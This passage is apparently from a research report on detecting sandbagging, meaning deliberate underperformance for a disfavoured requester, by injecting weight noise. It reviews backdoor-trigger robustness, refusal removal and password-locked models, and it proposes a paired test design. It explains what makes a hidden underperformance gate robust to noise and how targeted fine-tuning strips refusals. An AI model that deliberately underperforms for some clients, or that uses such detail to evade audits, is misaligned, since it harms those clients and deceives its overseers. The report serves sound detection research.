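A small change to the weights is also hard for random noise to undo. Suppose a developer changes 100,000 weights by 0.001 each. The length of this change, the square root of the sum of its squares, is about 0.32. Noise with σ = 0.003 typically moves the weights by about 0.003 in any one direction, including the direction that would reverse the change. Reversing it fully would take a draw more than 100 standard deviations from the mean. Noise can still stop the behaviour by disrupting how the rest of the network uses those weights, but this isn't likely just because the change is small.

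A narrow condition may make underperformance harder to break because a cue such as a company's name is distinctive, and the model can recognise it with the same well-practised skills it uses to read any name. The developer must also include plenty of good work for other requesters in the training data, or the model will do worse work for everybody. *SilentCall* notes that the response stops depending on the trigger when triggered examples outnumber ordinary ones. Training on both kinds of example separates the disfavoured name from all the others, which should widen the margins on both sides.

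A network may also store the same distinction in several places. If the gate averages 16 signals and noise disturbs each independently, the disturbance in the average is only a quarter as large. A gate that would have m = s with one signal would have m = 4s with 16, and the chance that one draw switches it off would drop from 16% to about 0.003%.

These arguments suggest that if a developer trained the model to underperform when it sees a clear name, that selectivity is more likely to be robust to noise than fragile. Less noise would probably disrupt it if the model responds to a vague hint of someone's nationality, or if nobody trained it to be selective.

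Noise raised the scores of password-locked models even though their default was bad work. This is evidence against the idea that noise helps with narrow behaviours because damage wipes out exceptions and returns a model to its default, which for those behaviours is good work.

Noise may disrupt whatever the latest training added and leave older abilities intact. Or it may shift the gate in both directions, with the tester keeping only the draws that happened to help. Under either explanation, a disfavoured requester could get good work again. A favoured requester should keep getting good work under the first explanation but sometimes get worse work under the second. The improvement ratios can't show which explanation is right because they record only the best noised copy.

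### Random changes to trained triggers and refusals

The closest test of how random weight noise affects a trained trigger comes from security research. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise reduced the success rate of a trigger trained into Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, to 65% at σ = 0.0003 and to under 12% from σ = 0.001. The model's general ability had collapsed by σ = 0.01, so there may be a range of noise between these levels that disables the trigger but leaves the model working. However, the trigger depended on a cue far fainter than a name in plain text, so it was probably easy to disrupt. The result shows that noise can break a narrow condition, but it is a poor guide to how often noise would do so when the prompt names a client outright.

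*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) added random noise to only part of the network in eight small language models, and an ordinary trigger still worked every time in all eight. The trigger may have been stored in the part of each network that received no noise.

Methods that shrink a model also provide evidence, because they change the weights without targeting any particular behaviour. Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a limited set of values, and pruning sets some weights to zero. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that triggers still worked more than 99% of the time after rounding to 8 bits, which allows 256 values. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) used ordinary triggers as a control, and they stayed close to 100% effective at every precision tested. These triggers also remained highly effective after pruning removed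 up to half of the weights in image models and up to 10% in RoBERTa, an older language model.

This is weaker evidence of robustness to noise than the percentages suggest. If the weights in a block run from −0.1 to 0.1, 8-bit rounding changes them by about 0.0002 on average, which is less than a quarter of the noise at σ = 0.001. The pruning removed the weights closest to zero, which usually matter least. A trigger could survive both rounding and pruning and still fail at the noise levels Tice and colleagues used.

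Refusal provides evidence at those levels. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found that models such as LLaMA2-7B-chat kept refusing harmful requests after small random changes to their weights, but that refusal failed abruptly once the changes became large enough. Larger models tolerated larger changes. A gate with a margin would behave in roughly this way.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the trained weights of three models, each with seven to eight billion weights, in random directions. They measured the models' refusal of harmful requests alongside their general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Each score stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. They call the stable region a basin.

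If the basin for refusal is narrower than the basin for an ability, some amount of noise will break refusal and leave the ability intact. This was possible in Mistral, whose refusal basin was much narrower than its basin for general knowledge. In the Llama and Qwen models, those two basins were about the same width and the coding basin was narrower, so noise would ruin the models' code before it stopped them from refusing. If a requester gate were as robust as refusal, weight noise would be nearly useless for the disfavoured organisation's payment code. But developers train refusal on a very large number of examples, so many requester gates may be less robust.

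Chen and colleagues also checked whether their few random directions were typical. They concluded with 99% confidence that refusal in Qwen2.5-7B stays fully intact in more than 90% of random directions at σ = 0.01. Refusal could still weaken in up to 10% of draws, and a tester using noise to break a gate doesn't need most draws to succeed. If refusal failed completely in 5% of draws, the tester would have a 23% chance of finding such a draw among five and more than a 99% chance among 100. The low odds per draw matter less if the tester can recognise success, which is easy with a mathematics answer and harder with a concealed security flaw.

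Noise in a model's activations has weakened refusal more clearly. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that it raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27% across several openly available models, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. Deeper safety training gave no extra protection. A tester would want this pattern, in which the restriction weakens before the ability does. But the effect was partial, and activation noise did little to unlock the password-locked mathematics model in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, even at noise levels where the model's performance with the password held up.

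*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that, also in models with no hidden underperformance, a random change to the weights improves a task only when the region of weights that produces the behaviour is wide enough to hit by chance. The researchers drew 300 random changes at several noise levels in each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of GSM8K problems, and retested them on another set. They found changes that still helped in 12 of the 18 models, and on average only 20% of the selected changes passed the retest. When a noised copy seems to restore the quality of work for a disfavoured requester, evaluators therefore need to confirm the result on new tasks.

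### Changes aimed at a weak point

Changing the weights in a chosen direction can break a behaviour much more easily than adding random noise can. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction instead of drawing one at random, a short step destroyed every ability they measured. The random and worst-case changes had the same total length, but random noise spreads this length over every direction. In a model with seven billion weights, a change aimed in one direction goes about 84,000 times (roughly the square root of seven billion) as far along it as random noise of equal length typically does.

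A targeted change to the weights can also remove a gate without harming the ability behind it. Ten steps of fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests made Qwen2.5-7B's refusals collapse but left its scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. *AsFT* (2025) found that refusal withstood much larger weight changes in some directions than in others. These results show that a gate can be easy to remove with a well-chosen change, but they provide little evidence about the effect of random noise.

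Random activation noise barely helped the password-locked mathematics model. However, in a comment on *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, the developer of a method that searches for influential changes to the activations reported finding one that raised a password-locked model's score from 3% to 23%. The model had the ability, and a suitable change existed, but random noise was a poor way to find it.

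Older experiments on image classifiers show that a targeted change to a network can disable behavior that appears only under a narrow condition. Some backdoors rely on neurons that are nearly inactive on ordinary images. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removed the least active neurons until accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by more than 4%, which left the networks immune to the backdoor.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) describes a search for small changes to neurons that would cause the most mistakes on ordinary images. With these changes, backdoored networks assigned most of the images they misclassified to the backdoor's target class, although none of those images contained the trigger. The equivalent in a language model would be underperformance that spreads to requesters it normally serves well. The search didn't require knowing the trigger, so a sudden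 spread of one kind of bad work to all requesters could itself be a warning sign. It is unknown whether random noise would produce the same pattern in a language model.

A theorem that Chen and colleagues adapt from earlier work connects aimed changes to random ones. Take any score between 0 and 1, and let p be its average when the model has noise of size σ. If somebody moves the original weights by a total length D, the average under the same noise is at least

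Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).

Now let the score be the share of disfavoured requests that get worse work. Suppose a developer finds a change to the weights, of length D, after which at most half of these requests get worse work under noise. Then adding noise to the original weights must restore normal work for at least a share Φ(−D/σ) of them. This is the gate model's formula with D/σ in place of m/s, and it holds for any network.

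The guarantee is usually too weak to be useful, because the length D of a useful change is large compared with σ. For the change to 100,000 weights described earlier, D/σ is more than 100 and the guaranteed share is practically zero. So even if a brief fine-tuning run closes a requester gap, that is no evidence that noise would close it too.

### Prompted, trained and inherited gaps

Noise should help most often when the gap between requesters comes from an instruction in the system prompt. The model has to keep track of the instruction, match the requester's name to it and then do worse work than its training encourages, so a fairly small disturbance could restore normal work. The experiments with instructed underperformance also give the most consistent evidence that noise helps. Trying many noise draws would probably turn up some that restore much of the disfavoured requester's score on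 short questions, but the effect would probably be smaller on long programs. The favoured requester's score might drop slightly, because a model that stops following one instruction may also miss some of the client's requirements.

Noise is less likely to close a gap that was trained into the model. If the developer trained on an exact name and many contrasting examples, most draws of noise will probably leave the gap almost unchanged until both requesters' scores collapse. Some draws may make the model work worse for people with similar names too. If the cue is faint, as it was for Loose and colleagues, noise is more likely to close the gap. The evidence in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also suggests that noise has a weaker effect on trained sandbagging, and the paper compares Cedar, a model that underperforms broadly, with Oak, which underperforms narrowly.

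If the gap is inherited, there may be no separate mechanism for noise to disable, only the model's general tendency to fit its answers to their context. Noise should then lower both requesters' scores together. The gap might widen or narrow depending on the random draw of noise, but few of the improvements would hold up on new tasks.

Refusals such as those of Claude Opus and DeepSeek-R1 are probably an exception. A refusal is more like an on/off switch than a gradual decline in quality is, even if nobody intended it to depend on the requester. If noise helps with an inherited gap, the model will probably stop refusing the disfavoured requester before its answers improve.

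## What noise did to one broadly and one narrowly underperforming model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025 with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to comparing broad and narrow underperformance under noise. The researchers made two models from the same original, neither of which responds to who is asking, and added noise to both. One does worse on almost everything unless its input contains a password, while the other is supposed to do worse on only one kind of task.

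### The auditing game

The noise tests were a late addition to a contest. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that underperformed by design and three harmless decoys. The red team made one decoy look suspicious by having it occasionally switch into Greek, Chinese or Arabic in the middle of its reasoning. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. It could compare them with one weaker model known to be honest.

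The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first round, when it could read the models' answers, change the prompts and examine internal activity. It had another 80 in the second round, when it could also retrain the models. It judged one of the five models correctly after the first round and two after the second. Its first report recommended releasing only Cedar, which was one of the two underperforming models.

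The researchers tried noise only after the game, when everyone knew which models were underperforming. Success would be weak evidence that auditors could have won the game by adding noise, because the researchers could adjust their settings knowing the answer. A disappointing result is more informative, since an auditor without that knowledge would probably do no better.

### Cedar and Oak

The red team made both models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights. Cedar imitates a much smaller relative, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unless its input begins with a password. The red team trained it to match the probabilities that the small model gives to each possible next word, which imitates the model more fully than copying its finished answers. Four-fifths of the training text was educational writing from the web, and none came from the tests in the game, but Cedar imitates the small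 model on those tests too. One question asks how many musical instruments are in a list that also contains a couch and four chairs. Cedar numbers the entries, including the chairs, counts five trombones as one, and answers eight. With the password, it correctly answers eleven.

Oak is supposed to do badly only on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model uses tools on a test computer to find a hidden piece of text, often by exploiting a security weakness. It does badly when the prompt describes the tools in the usual format, and better when one small detail of the format is changed. Its training data included about 21,000 examples of poor work in the usual format and 49,000 of good work in the altered one. Oak fails mostly by writing tool commands incorrectly, so they don't run. The red team noted that a program that accepted less exact commands might remove the performance gap between the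 two formats.

Both models are locked by default. A password unlocks Cedar, and an altered format unlocks Oak. To qualify as a sandbagger in the game, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher unlocked than locked on at least one test.

### The noise tests and their results

The researchers added noise through low-rank adapters to Cedar and Oak, both locked and unlocked, using a range of noise levels and several draws. They had first tested this kind of noise on models prompted to do badly, and it typically doubled their scores, so the adapters probably don't fully explain the weaker results on Cedar and Oak.

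Their improvement ratio, ξ, differs slightly from the φ that Tice and colleagues used:

ξ = (highest accuracy at any noise level in any draw) / (average accuracy without noise)

φ divides by one noise-free score, so an unluckily low baseline inflates it. Averaging several noise-free runs reduces this problem. But the maximum in ξ appears to include the runs at noise level zero, and the best of those is at least as high as their average. If so, ξ can never fall below 1, even when noise only does harm, whereas φ can.

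The average ξ was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well (p = 0.018). The ratios varied a lot around these averages, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If both sets follow a bell curve, a random ratio from the underperforming cases will be higher than a random ratio from the others only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers concluded that adding noise can sometimes reveal tasks on which a model could do better, but that it is unreliable. In a commentary on LessWrong, Taylor and Bloom, who both worked on the game, add that the method took a surprising amount of computation.

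The difference may be less certain than the p-value of 0.018 suggests. With those spreads, a comparison of two independent groups would need about 35 ratios in each group to reach that value, though a paired comparison would need fewer. Two models and a handful of tasks provide that many ratios only if repeated draws on the same task count separately, and such draws are not independent evidence.

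Chance also raises the ratio of best to average score more when a model is underperforming. If noise had no effect, a tester who ran Cedar five times on the game's 78 capture-the-flag challenges would still see some runs score higher than others. If every challenge were an independent gamble, the best run would typically score 1.20 times the average for the locked model, which solves 31%, but only 1.11 times the average for the unlocked model, which solves 58%. Real scores vary less than this, because a model nearly always solves the easy challenges and fails the hard ones. Still, chance could explain some of the difference between 1.094 and 1.038.

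### How a small gap limits the ratio

The average ratio of 1.094 is well below the doubling seen in models instructed to do badly, but noise can only restore the performance a model loses when locked, and Cedar and Oak often lost little. If noise removed the underperformance completely and did nothing else, the ratio would be the unlocked score divided by the locked one. For Cedar on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, this is 0.90/0.75, or 1.20. The table gives the same calculation for the other tasks, and its last column shows how much of the gap between locked and unlocked scores a ratio of 1.094 would close.

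| Model and task | Locked | Unlocked | Original Llama | Ratio at full recovery | Gap closed at 1.094 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 47% |
| Cedar, writing code (BigCodeBench) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 103% |
| Cedar, expert science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 43% |
| Cedar, capture-the-flag | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.87 | 11% |
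| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 15% |
| Oak, capture-the-flag | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 20% |
| Oak, tic-tac-toe | 0.37 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 174% |

The ratio is below 2 in every row, so noise could not have doubled any of these scores just by unlocking the model. A prompt can push a model's score much closer to zero, which leaves room for a larger ratio. Part of the contrast between prompted and trained underperformance therefore comes from the difference in starting scores.

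The small gaps don't fully explain the low ratio. In five rows, the unlocked model beats the locked one by more than five points. If noise had fully restored the locked model's performance in those rows, their average ratio would be 1.48. If the reported 1.094 comes from roughly these cases, noise achieved about a fifth of the possible increase, and some of that was probably due to chance.

Noise can also raise a score past full recovery. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard, above the 1.20 in the table. If its locked score was the same in the noise tests as in the game, the best noised copy scored 0.94, higher than both the unlocked Cedar and the original Llama. Even this result, the most impressive of these, may not come entirely from restored ability. Either that copy was lucky, or the noise improved the model in some way unrelated to the password, as it did for many honest models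 in Gan and Isola's experiments.

The same arithmetic applies to requester gaps, which can be small. In CrowdStrike's test of code for a control system in Tibet, full recovery would raise the share of code without vulnerabilities from 72.8% to 81%, a ratio of only 1.11. A tester could easily mistake that for luck. The share of the gap recovered would be much more informative.

### Noise gains and under-elicitation

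The researchers also asked whether the effect of noise depends on deliberate underperformance or on any score below a model's potential. For each model and task, both locked and unlocked, they compared the improvement ratio with how far the noise-free score had fallen from the original Llama's. The correlation was 0.74, so the size of the drop accounts for about 55% of the variation in the ratios.

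The relationship was about equally steep for locked and unlocked models, which matters more than the correlation itself. An unlocked Oak, for example, is not supposed to be holding anything back, but it solves 41% of the capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 56% for the original Llama. Its training seems to have done some accidental damage. If noise worked only by disabling a lock, it should do little to reverse such losses. The researchers concluded that noise can be used to detect under-elicitation in general, and to find where a model underperforms but not why.

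The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation alone is weak support for it, because a low score both increases the drop from the original and raises the ratio by shrinking its denominator. If noise added three points to every score, a model that starts at 0.90 would get a ratio of 1.03, and one that starts at 0.30 would get 1.10. Oak's tic-tac-toe scores are also so far below the original (63 points when locked and 61 when unlocked) that they could account for much of the correlation by themselves.

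Taylor and Bloom give another reason why noise might not distinguish a password-locked model from an honest one that needs a better prompt, which is that both do better under some condition the tester hasn't found. They also suspect that Cedar and Oak don't represent themselves as underperforming, because the red team trained them to imitate a weaker model rather than to follow a policy of doing badly.

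If noise acts on under-elicitation of any kind, it might help a disfavoured requester even when nobody intended the gap. Inherited gaps may then be slightly easier to reduce than the argument about gates suggested. But noise may also improve the work for favoured requesters. If we treat the unlocked Cedar as the favoured case and the locked Cedar as the disfavoured one, applying the average ratios to BIG-Bench Hard raises the locked score from 0.75 to 0.82 and the unlocked score from 0.90 to 0.93, so the gap shrinks only from 15 points to about 11. Even this may be too optimistic, because each ratio uses its own best noised copy, and the best copy for one requester may not be the best for the other.

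### Oak's result on tic-tac-toe

The main text of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* states that Oak underperforms only on capture-the-flag, but the appendix on noise describes tic-tac-toe as a task where Oak sandbags. In that task, the model plays through tools against a perfect opponent and passes if it wins or draws. The appendix reports a strong gain from noise on tic-tac-toe but none on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which Oak does not sandbag.

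The scores support the main text. Oak passes 37% of the time when locked and 39% when unlocked, so the format meant to control its performance makes almost no difference, and under the game's ten-point rule this would not count as sandbagging. But the original Llama passes every time, so Oak has lost most of its ability to complete this task, and unlocking it doesn't restore that ability.

The training to write faulty commands may have spread to another task that uses tools, regardless of the format. The fine-tuning may also have damaged Oak's use of tools more generally, which would fit its losses on capture-the-flag when unlocked. In either case, noise could have raised the score by making Oak's commands valid again, much as it fixed the formatting of honest models' answers. The scores may be unreliable, though, because many runs hit the time limit, which led the red team to leave tic-tac-toe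 out of Oak's part of the game.

The tic-tac-toe gain is the strongest noise result reported for Oak, but it is weak evidence that narrow underperformance is fragile. Disabling Oak's condition would produce a ratio of only about 1.05 on this task, so most of the gain must have come from something else. If tic-tac-toe were labeled a sandbagging task, Oak would underperform on two quite different tasks and would no longer be a good example of a narrow model. If the researchers counted tic-tac-toe among the tasks where Oak underperforms, moving it to the other group would also reduce the difference between the overall averages of 1.094 and 1.038.

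Noise also improved Oak's results on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, where the red team had not meant it to underperform. On BIG-Bench Hard, Oak scored 0.80 before noise was added, compared with 0.88 for the original Llama, so noise could have recovered lost ability. On GPQA Diamond, Oak scored 0.49 and the original 0.48, so any real gain there must be ability that the original also failed to show.

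Capture-the-flag is therefore the only task that tests Oak's narrow condition. Cedar underperforms on it too, but comparing the two models directly would not isolate the effect of breadth, because they also differ in other ways. Cedar's gap on this task is 27 points and Oak's is 13. The red team also trained Cedar to match probabilities, mostly on general text, and Oak to reproduce finished answers, mostly about tools. If noise helped one model more than the other, any of these differences might be responsible. The researchers do not claim that either model was easier to break.

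They were somewhat surprised to find that noise can raise scores on long, multi-step tasks, although the signal was less clear than on short questions. This is modestly encouraging for longer work such as the payments code.

### Tests on other locked models

The institute released its models so that others could continue the work, but nobody appears to have published further noise tests on Cedar or Oak. Taylor and Bloom also point to a third released model, Willow, which was not ready in time for the game. The red team trained Willow on answers from a model instructed to underperform, then used reinforcement learning to remove the obvious signs. Taylor and Bloom think Willow is more likely than Cedar or Oak to represent itself as holding back. Noise should help Willow more than Cedar if it works by disrupting a decision to do badly, but the two should respond alike, after accounting for their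 performance gaps, if noise just corrects under-elicitation.

Noise has worked poorly on other locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports that two password-locked Mistral models, one base and one instruction-tuned, scored about 16% with weight noise. With five worked examples in the prompt and unchanged weights, they scored 58% and 51%, which shows that they still had much of the ability that noise did not recover.

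The same comparison included circuit-broken Mistral models, the kind that Tan and colleagues could not unlock by resetting a single layer. Adding noise did not unlock them either. With noise, the base version scored 0% and the instruction-tuned version 0.1%, but the base version scored 61% when the experimenters wrote the opening of its answer.

### A task and a format in place of a requester

Like a requester-conditional model, Oak does better or worse work on the same task depending on a detail of the prompt that should be irrelevant. For Oak, though, that detail is formatting, and it has an effect only in tasks with tools. A requester-conditional model has to connect a person's or company's name, perhaps with several spellings, to any task that client sends.

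Oak's poor work also differs from sabotage of a client's code. Oak repeats one mistake in its commands, which noise might disrupt all at once. Sabotaging code requires a flaw that suits each program, and a noised copy could stop making one kind of flaw while still making others. Also, more than a quarter of Oak's training examples showed poor work, while a developer targeting one rarely mentioned company might use far fewer.

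Oak also performs poorly by default, like other password-locked models, whereas a requester gap appears only under the disfavoured name. The AI Security Institute's short project summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, cautions that password locking may not represent how real sandbagging would emerge. A further difficulty for requester gaps is that much of noise's effect on Oak, especially on tic-tac-toe, seems to have had little to do with its password condition.

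## How to test whether noise restores work for a disfavoured requester

### Why an overall score hides a repair

A tester running the standard noise sweep on a model that underperforms for one requester would probably detect no improvement, even if the noise repaired the behaviour completely. Suppose 2% of test requests come from the disfavoured requester, and the model scores 0.60 on those and 0.80 on the rest. The overall score is 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.60, or 0.796. If noise raises the 0.60 to 0.80 and leaves the other score unchanged, the overall score becomes 0.80, an improvement ratio of 0.80/0.796, or about 1.005.

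Honest models can exceed that ratio by chance. In the comparisons by Tice and colleagues, models with no reason to underperform had ratios between 1.000 and 1.143. In this example, the disfavoured requester would have to send half of all requests for the ratio to exceed 1.143. Even if the model failed every disfavoured request, full repair would give a ratio of only 1.020. A longer test is also impractical, because measuring the overall score with a standard error of half the 0.004 improvement takes about 40,000 questions.

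The tester therefore has to score each requester separately.

### The same tasks under several names

In a paired design, the tester writes several versions of each task that differ only in who is asking. One version names the favoured requester, one the disfavoured requester, and one a neutral requester whom the model has no reason to treat unusually. The tester runs every version on the unaltered model, then on each noised copy. The tester uses the same random numbers for all versions, so if a noise draw damages the model's general ability, every requester's score falls. Pairing also makes the comparison more precise because the task is equally hard whichever requester is named.

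Researchers now fairly often measure differences between requesters this way, though without adding noise. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) pairs each prompt with eight combinations of age, gender and nationality. It puts a short sentence about the user immediately before the task and keeps the task text the same.

The neutral version should name an invented organisation of the same kind instead of leaving the name out, because just having a biography in the prompt lowered Llama 3's scores. The tester can use the neutral score to see whether the disfavoured requester gets worse work than normal or the favoured one gets better work. After adding noise, the tester can also use it to check whether requesters who were neither favoured nor disfavoured now get poor work too.

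Small differences in wording can be mistaken for differences between requesters. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that particular parts of a sentence and their position in the prompt significantly affect how often open models write insecure code. In the experiment with the developer's note, Tice and colleagues found that Mistral Large returned to full performance when they deleted one phrase about its answers being monitored. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of telling Llama 3.3 70B who the user was. With two of the wordings, the identities' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.9 points, and with a third by 1.3. Adding "I was born in 1985" changed accuracy by about two points.

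Raw differences between requesters can be misleading because some arise by chance. In the largest recent audit of code, *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) ran 30.7 million Python programs that seven models had written for 542 short tasks. The prompts gave the model a gender, one of 112 countries or one of 234 occupations. To estimate the spread that chance would produce, Eren and colleagues shuffled the results of each task among the identities 1,000 times, then compared the real spread with the shuffled one. For country, the median ratio of the two was 1.00, which is what chance would produce. Country still had the widest raw spread in how closely the code resembled a reference solution in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test, because each country had relatively few programs and therefore a less stable average. Occupation had a real but tiny effect.

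These identities belonged to the model, not the person asking, so the audit is only indirect evidence about requesters. The shuffling test works equally well for requesters. Eren and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of gender from that of wording. To separate the two, they recommend combining every identity with every paraphrase and collecting several answers to each exact prompt. A noise experiment needs the same precautions.

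A different name can also change the right answer. A bank in Tibet may face different payment rules from a bank in Texas, and code that reflects this isn't worse. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) has auditors rate how closely two prompts ask for the same thing, deducting marks when a different named entity affects the answer. It then analyses all the pairs, and repeats the analysis on only the close matches. For requester gaps, it would be simplest to drop any task in which the client's location or business affects the right answer.

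### A model with the behaviour and a model without it

The first experiment should use a model that the tester has trained to have a requester gap, because then the tester knows that the model has the ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a model qualified only if a password improved its score by ten points, the improvement was repeatable and statistically significant on 100 questions, and the password contained no help with the task. These requirements can also be used for a requester gap, with the favoured name in place of the password.

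The game's significance test, McNemar's test, uses only the tasks that the model passes for one requester and fails for the other. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the model passes 15 only for the favoured requester and 5 only for the disfavoured one, a gap of ten points. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If the numbers are 25 and 15, the gap is still ten points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The second model might have a real gap, but it would need testing on more tasks to qualify.

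The tester also needs a control model without the behaviour. Both models should start from the same original model and train on the same tasks, one with poor answers for the disfavoured name and the other with good answers for every name. The tester then adds the same noise to both. If the control model also does better for the disfavoured name, the noise probably improves performance in general.

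Repeated attempts can account for much of the improvement seen with noise. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, weight noise with selection and voting raised OLMo-3's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 63.3% to 80.7%, but voting over answers randomly sampled from the unaltered model reached 77.7%. The tester should therefore also give the unaltered model as many attempts as the noised copies get.

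### The requester gap and the restoration fraction

Let F₀ and D₀ be the favoured and disfavoured requesters' scores without noise, and let F and D be their scores on one noised copy. The requester gap is

G₀ = F₀ − D₀ without noise, and G = F − D with noise.

The restoration fraction is the share of the original gap that the disfavoured requester regains:

R = (D − D₀) / (F₀ − D₀)

R is 0 if noise leaves the disfavoured requester's score unchanged, 1 if it raises that score to the favoured requester's original score, and negative if it lowers it. The table shows three possible noise draws for a model that, without noise, scores 0.80 for the favoured requester and 0.60 for the disfavoured one.

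| | Favoured | Disfavoured | Requester gap | Reduction in the gap | Restoration fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | | |
| Draw A | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 85% | 0.75 |
| Draw B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 85% | −0.25 |
| Draw C | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.75 |

The gap in work quality between the two requesters isn't enough to tell whether noise has restored the disfavoured requester's work or levelled down. Noise draws A and B shrink the gap equally. With draw A, the disfavoured requester gets much better work and the favoured requester loses almost nothing, while draw B levels down, giving both worse work than the disfavoured requester got before.

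Draw C shows why the restoration fraction isn't enough either. The disfavoured requester gains as much as in draw A, but the favoured requester also gains 0.10, so a general improvement like the one in OLMo-3 probably accounts for much of the change. The tester should report both requesters' scores and the control model's scores alongside R.

The control model also helps explain draw B. If the control model's scores fall to about 0.58 under the same noise, the noise has probably damaged the ability itself. If they stay near 0.80, the gate may now be firing for everybody, in which case the neutral requester's score would fall along with the favoured one's.

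R is unreliable when the original gap is small. An error of 0.03 in the disfavoured score changes R by 0.15 if the gap is 0.20, but by almost 0.4 if the gap is 0.08, as in CrowdStrike's result for Tibet.

An average over many requesters can hide a low score for one of them. Zhang and colleagues summarise differences between identities with personalization bias, the average distance of each identity's score from the mean of all of them. If 19 names score 0.80 and one scores 0.60, the mean is 0.79 and the personalization bias is only 0.019, about a tenth of the 0.20 gap between the disfavoured requester and the others. Personalization bias is a sensible measure of how much a model's work varies overall, but a tester looking for one disfavoured requester has to check each name's score individually.

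### Luck in choosing the best draw

The best of 500 scores can look like a repair through luck alone. Suppose the test has 400 tasks and noise does not change the gap, so every noised copy has a true score of 0.60 for the disfavoured requester. If the scores were independent, the best would typically be about 0.67. The restoration fraction would then be 0.37, or about 0.53 with 200 tasks.

The remedy is to choose the draw on one half of the tasks and score it on the other. If noise does nothing, the winning copy may score 0.70 on the first 200 tasks, but it should score about 0.60 on the second 200, giving an R of about zero. Splitting the tasks makes the estimate less precise. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the disfavoured score is 0.035, which is 0.17 on the scale of R. However, the tester has to run only the winning copy on the second set, so that set can be much larger. With 2,000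 new tasks, the standard error of R from this source falls to about 0.05.

On the first half, the tester should pick the draw with the highest disfavoured score among those that leave the favoured score nearly intact. Picking the draw with the smallest gap between the two scores would favour draws like B, and would often select a copy that no longer works at all.

Luck also affects which name looks disfavoured. If a model treats 20 names identically, with a true score of 0.80 for each, the unluckiest name will typically score about 0.76 on 400 tasks. A tester who calls that name disfavoured and runs the test again will see its score return to about 0.80 with or without noise, and may conclude that the noise fixed the problem completely. The tester should therefore also use the first half of the tasks to pick out the suspicious name, then confirm the gap on the second half before adding any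 noise.

Splitting the tasks rules out luck but not a real general improvement, because OLMo-3 improved on problems that weren't used to choose the noised copies. Comparisons with the favoured requester and the control model are still needed to rule that out.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) sets out three conditions for accepting a paired result, which would suit this experiment. The confidence interval for the difference must exclude zero, its lower end must exceed a minimum worthwhile effect, and the investigators must have settled the procedure before seeing the results. Suppose the tester decides beforehand that a gain of less than 0.05 would be worthless to the disfavoured requester. On 400 new tasks, draw A turns 20% of that requester's results from failures into passes and 5% from passes into failures. The gain is 0.15, with a 95% interval from about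 0.10 to 0.20, so the result meets the conditions. If the true original gap is 0.20, R lies between about 0.5 and 1.

### What the full design costs

A tester who doesn't know which name is disfavoured might try 20 of them. With 100 noise levels and five draws at each level, this makes 10,000 evaluation runs per benchmark, or four million answers at 400 tasks per run. Testing the control model as well doubles both numbers.

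This is practical when answers are short. Tice and colleagues put the cost of all their experiments at about $2,600. Testing one model on one multiple-choice benchmark took roughly 500 minutes on a single graphics processor, and GSM8k took about five times as long because the models had to write out their working. The 500 minutes seem to cover about 5,000 runs. If so, 10,000 runs would take about 17 hours with one-letter answers and three and a half days with mathematics. But if one run of a test with long programs takes ten minutes, 10,000 runs would take 69 days.

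The tester can't save money by fixing the noise level beforehand. When Tice and colleagues looked for the most effective σ, it was 0.0004 for Mistral-7B on a general-knowledge test and 0.0052 for a password-locked DeepSeek model on GSM8k, which is thirteen times as much. A sweep in stages would be cheaper:

1. Try 20 noise levels with five draws under the favoured name only, to find how much noise the ability survives. This takes 100 runs.
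2. Within that range, try ten levels with 20 draws under the favoured, disfavoured and neutral names, which takes 600 runs.
3. Run the five most promising copies under all 20 names, for another 100.

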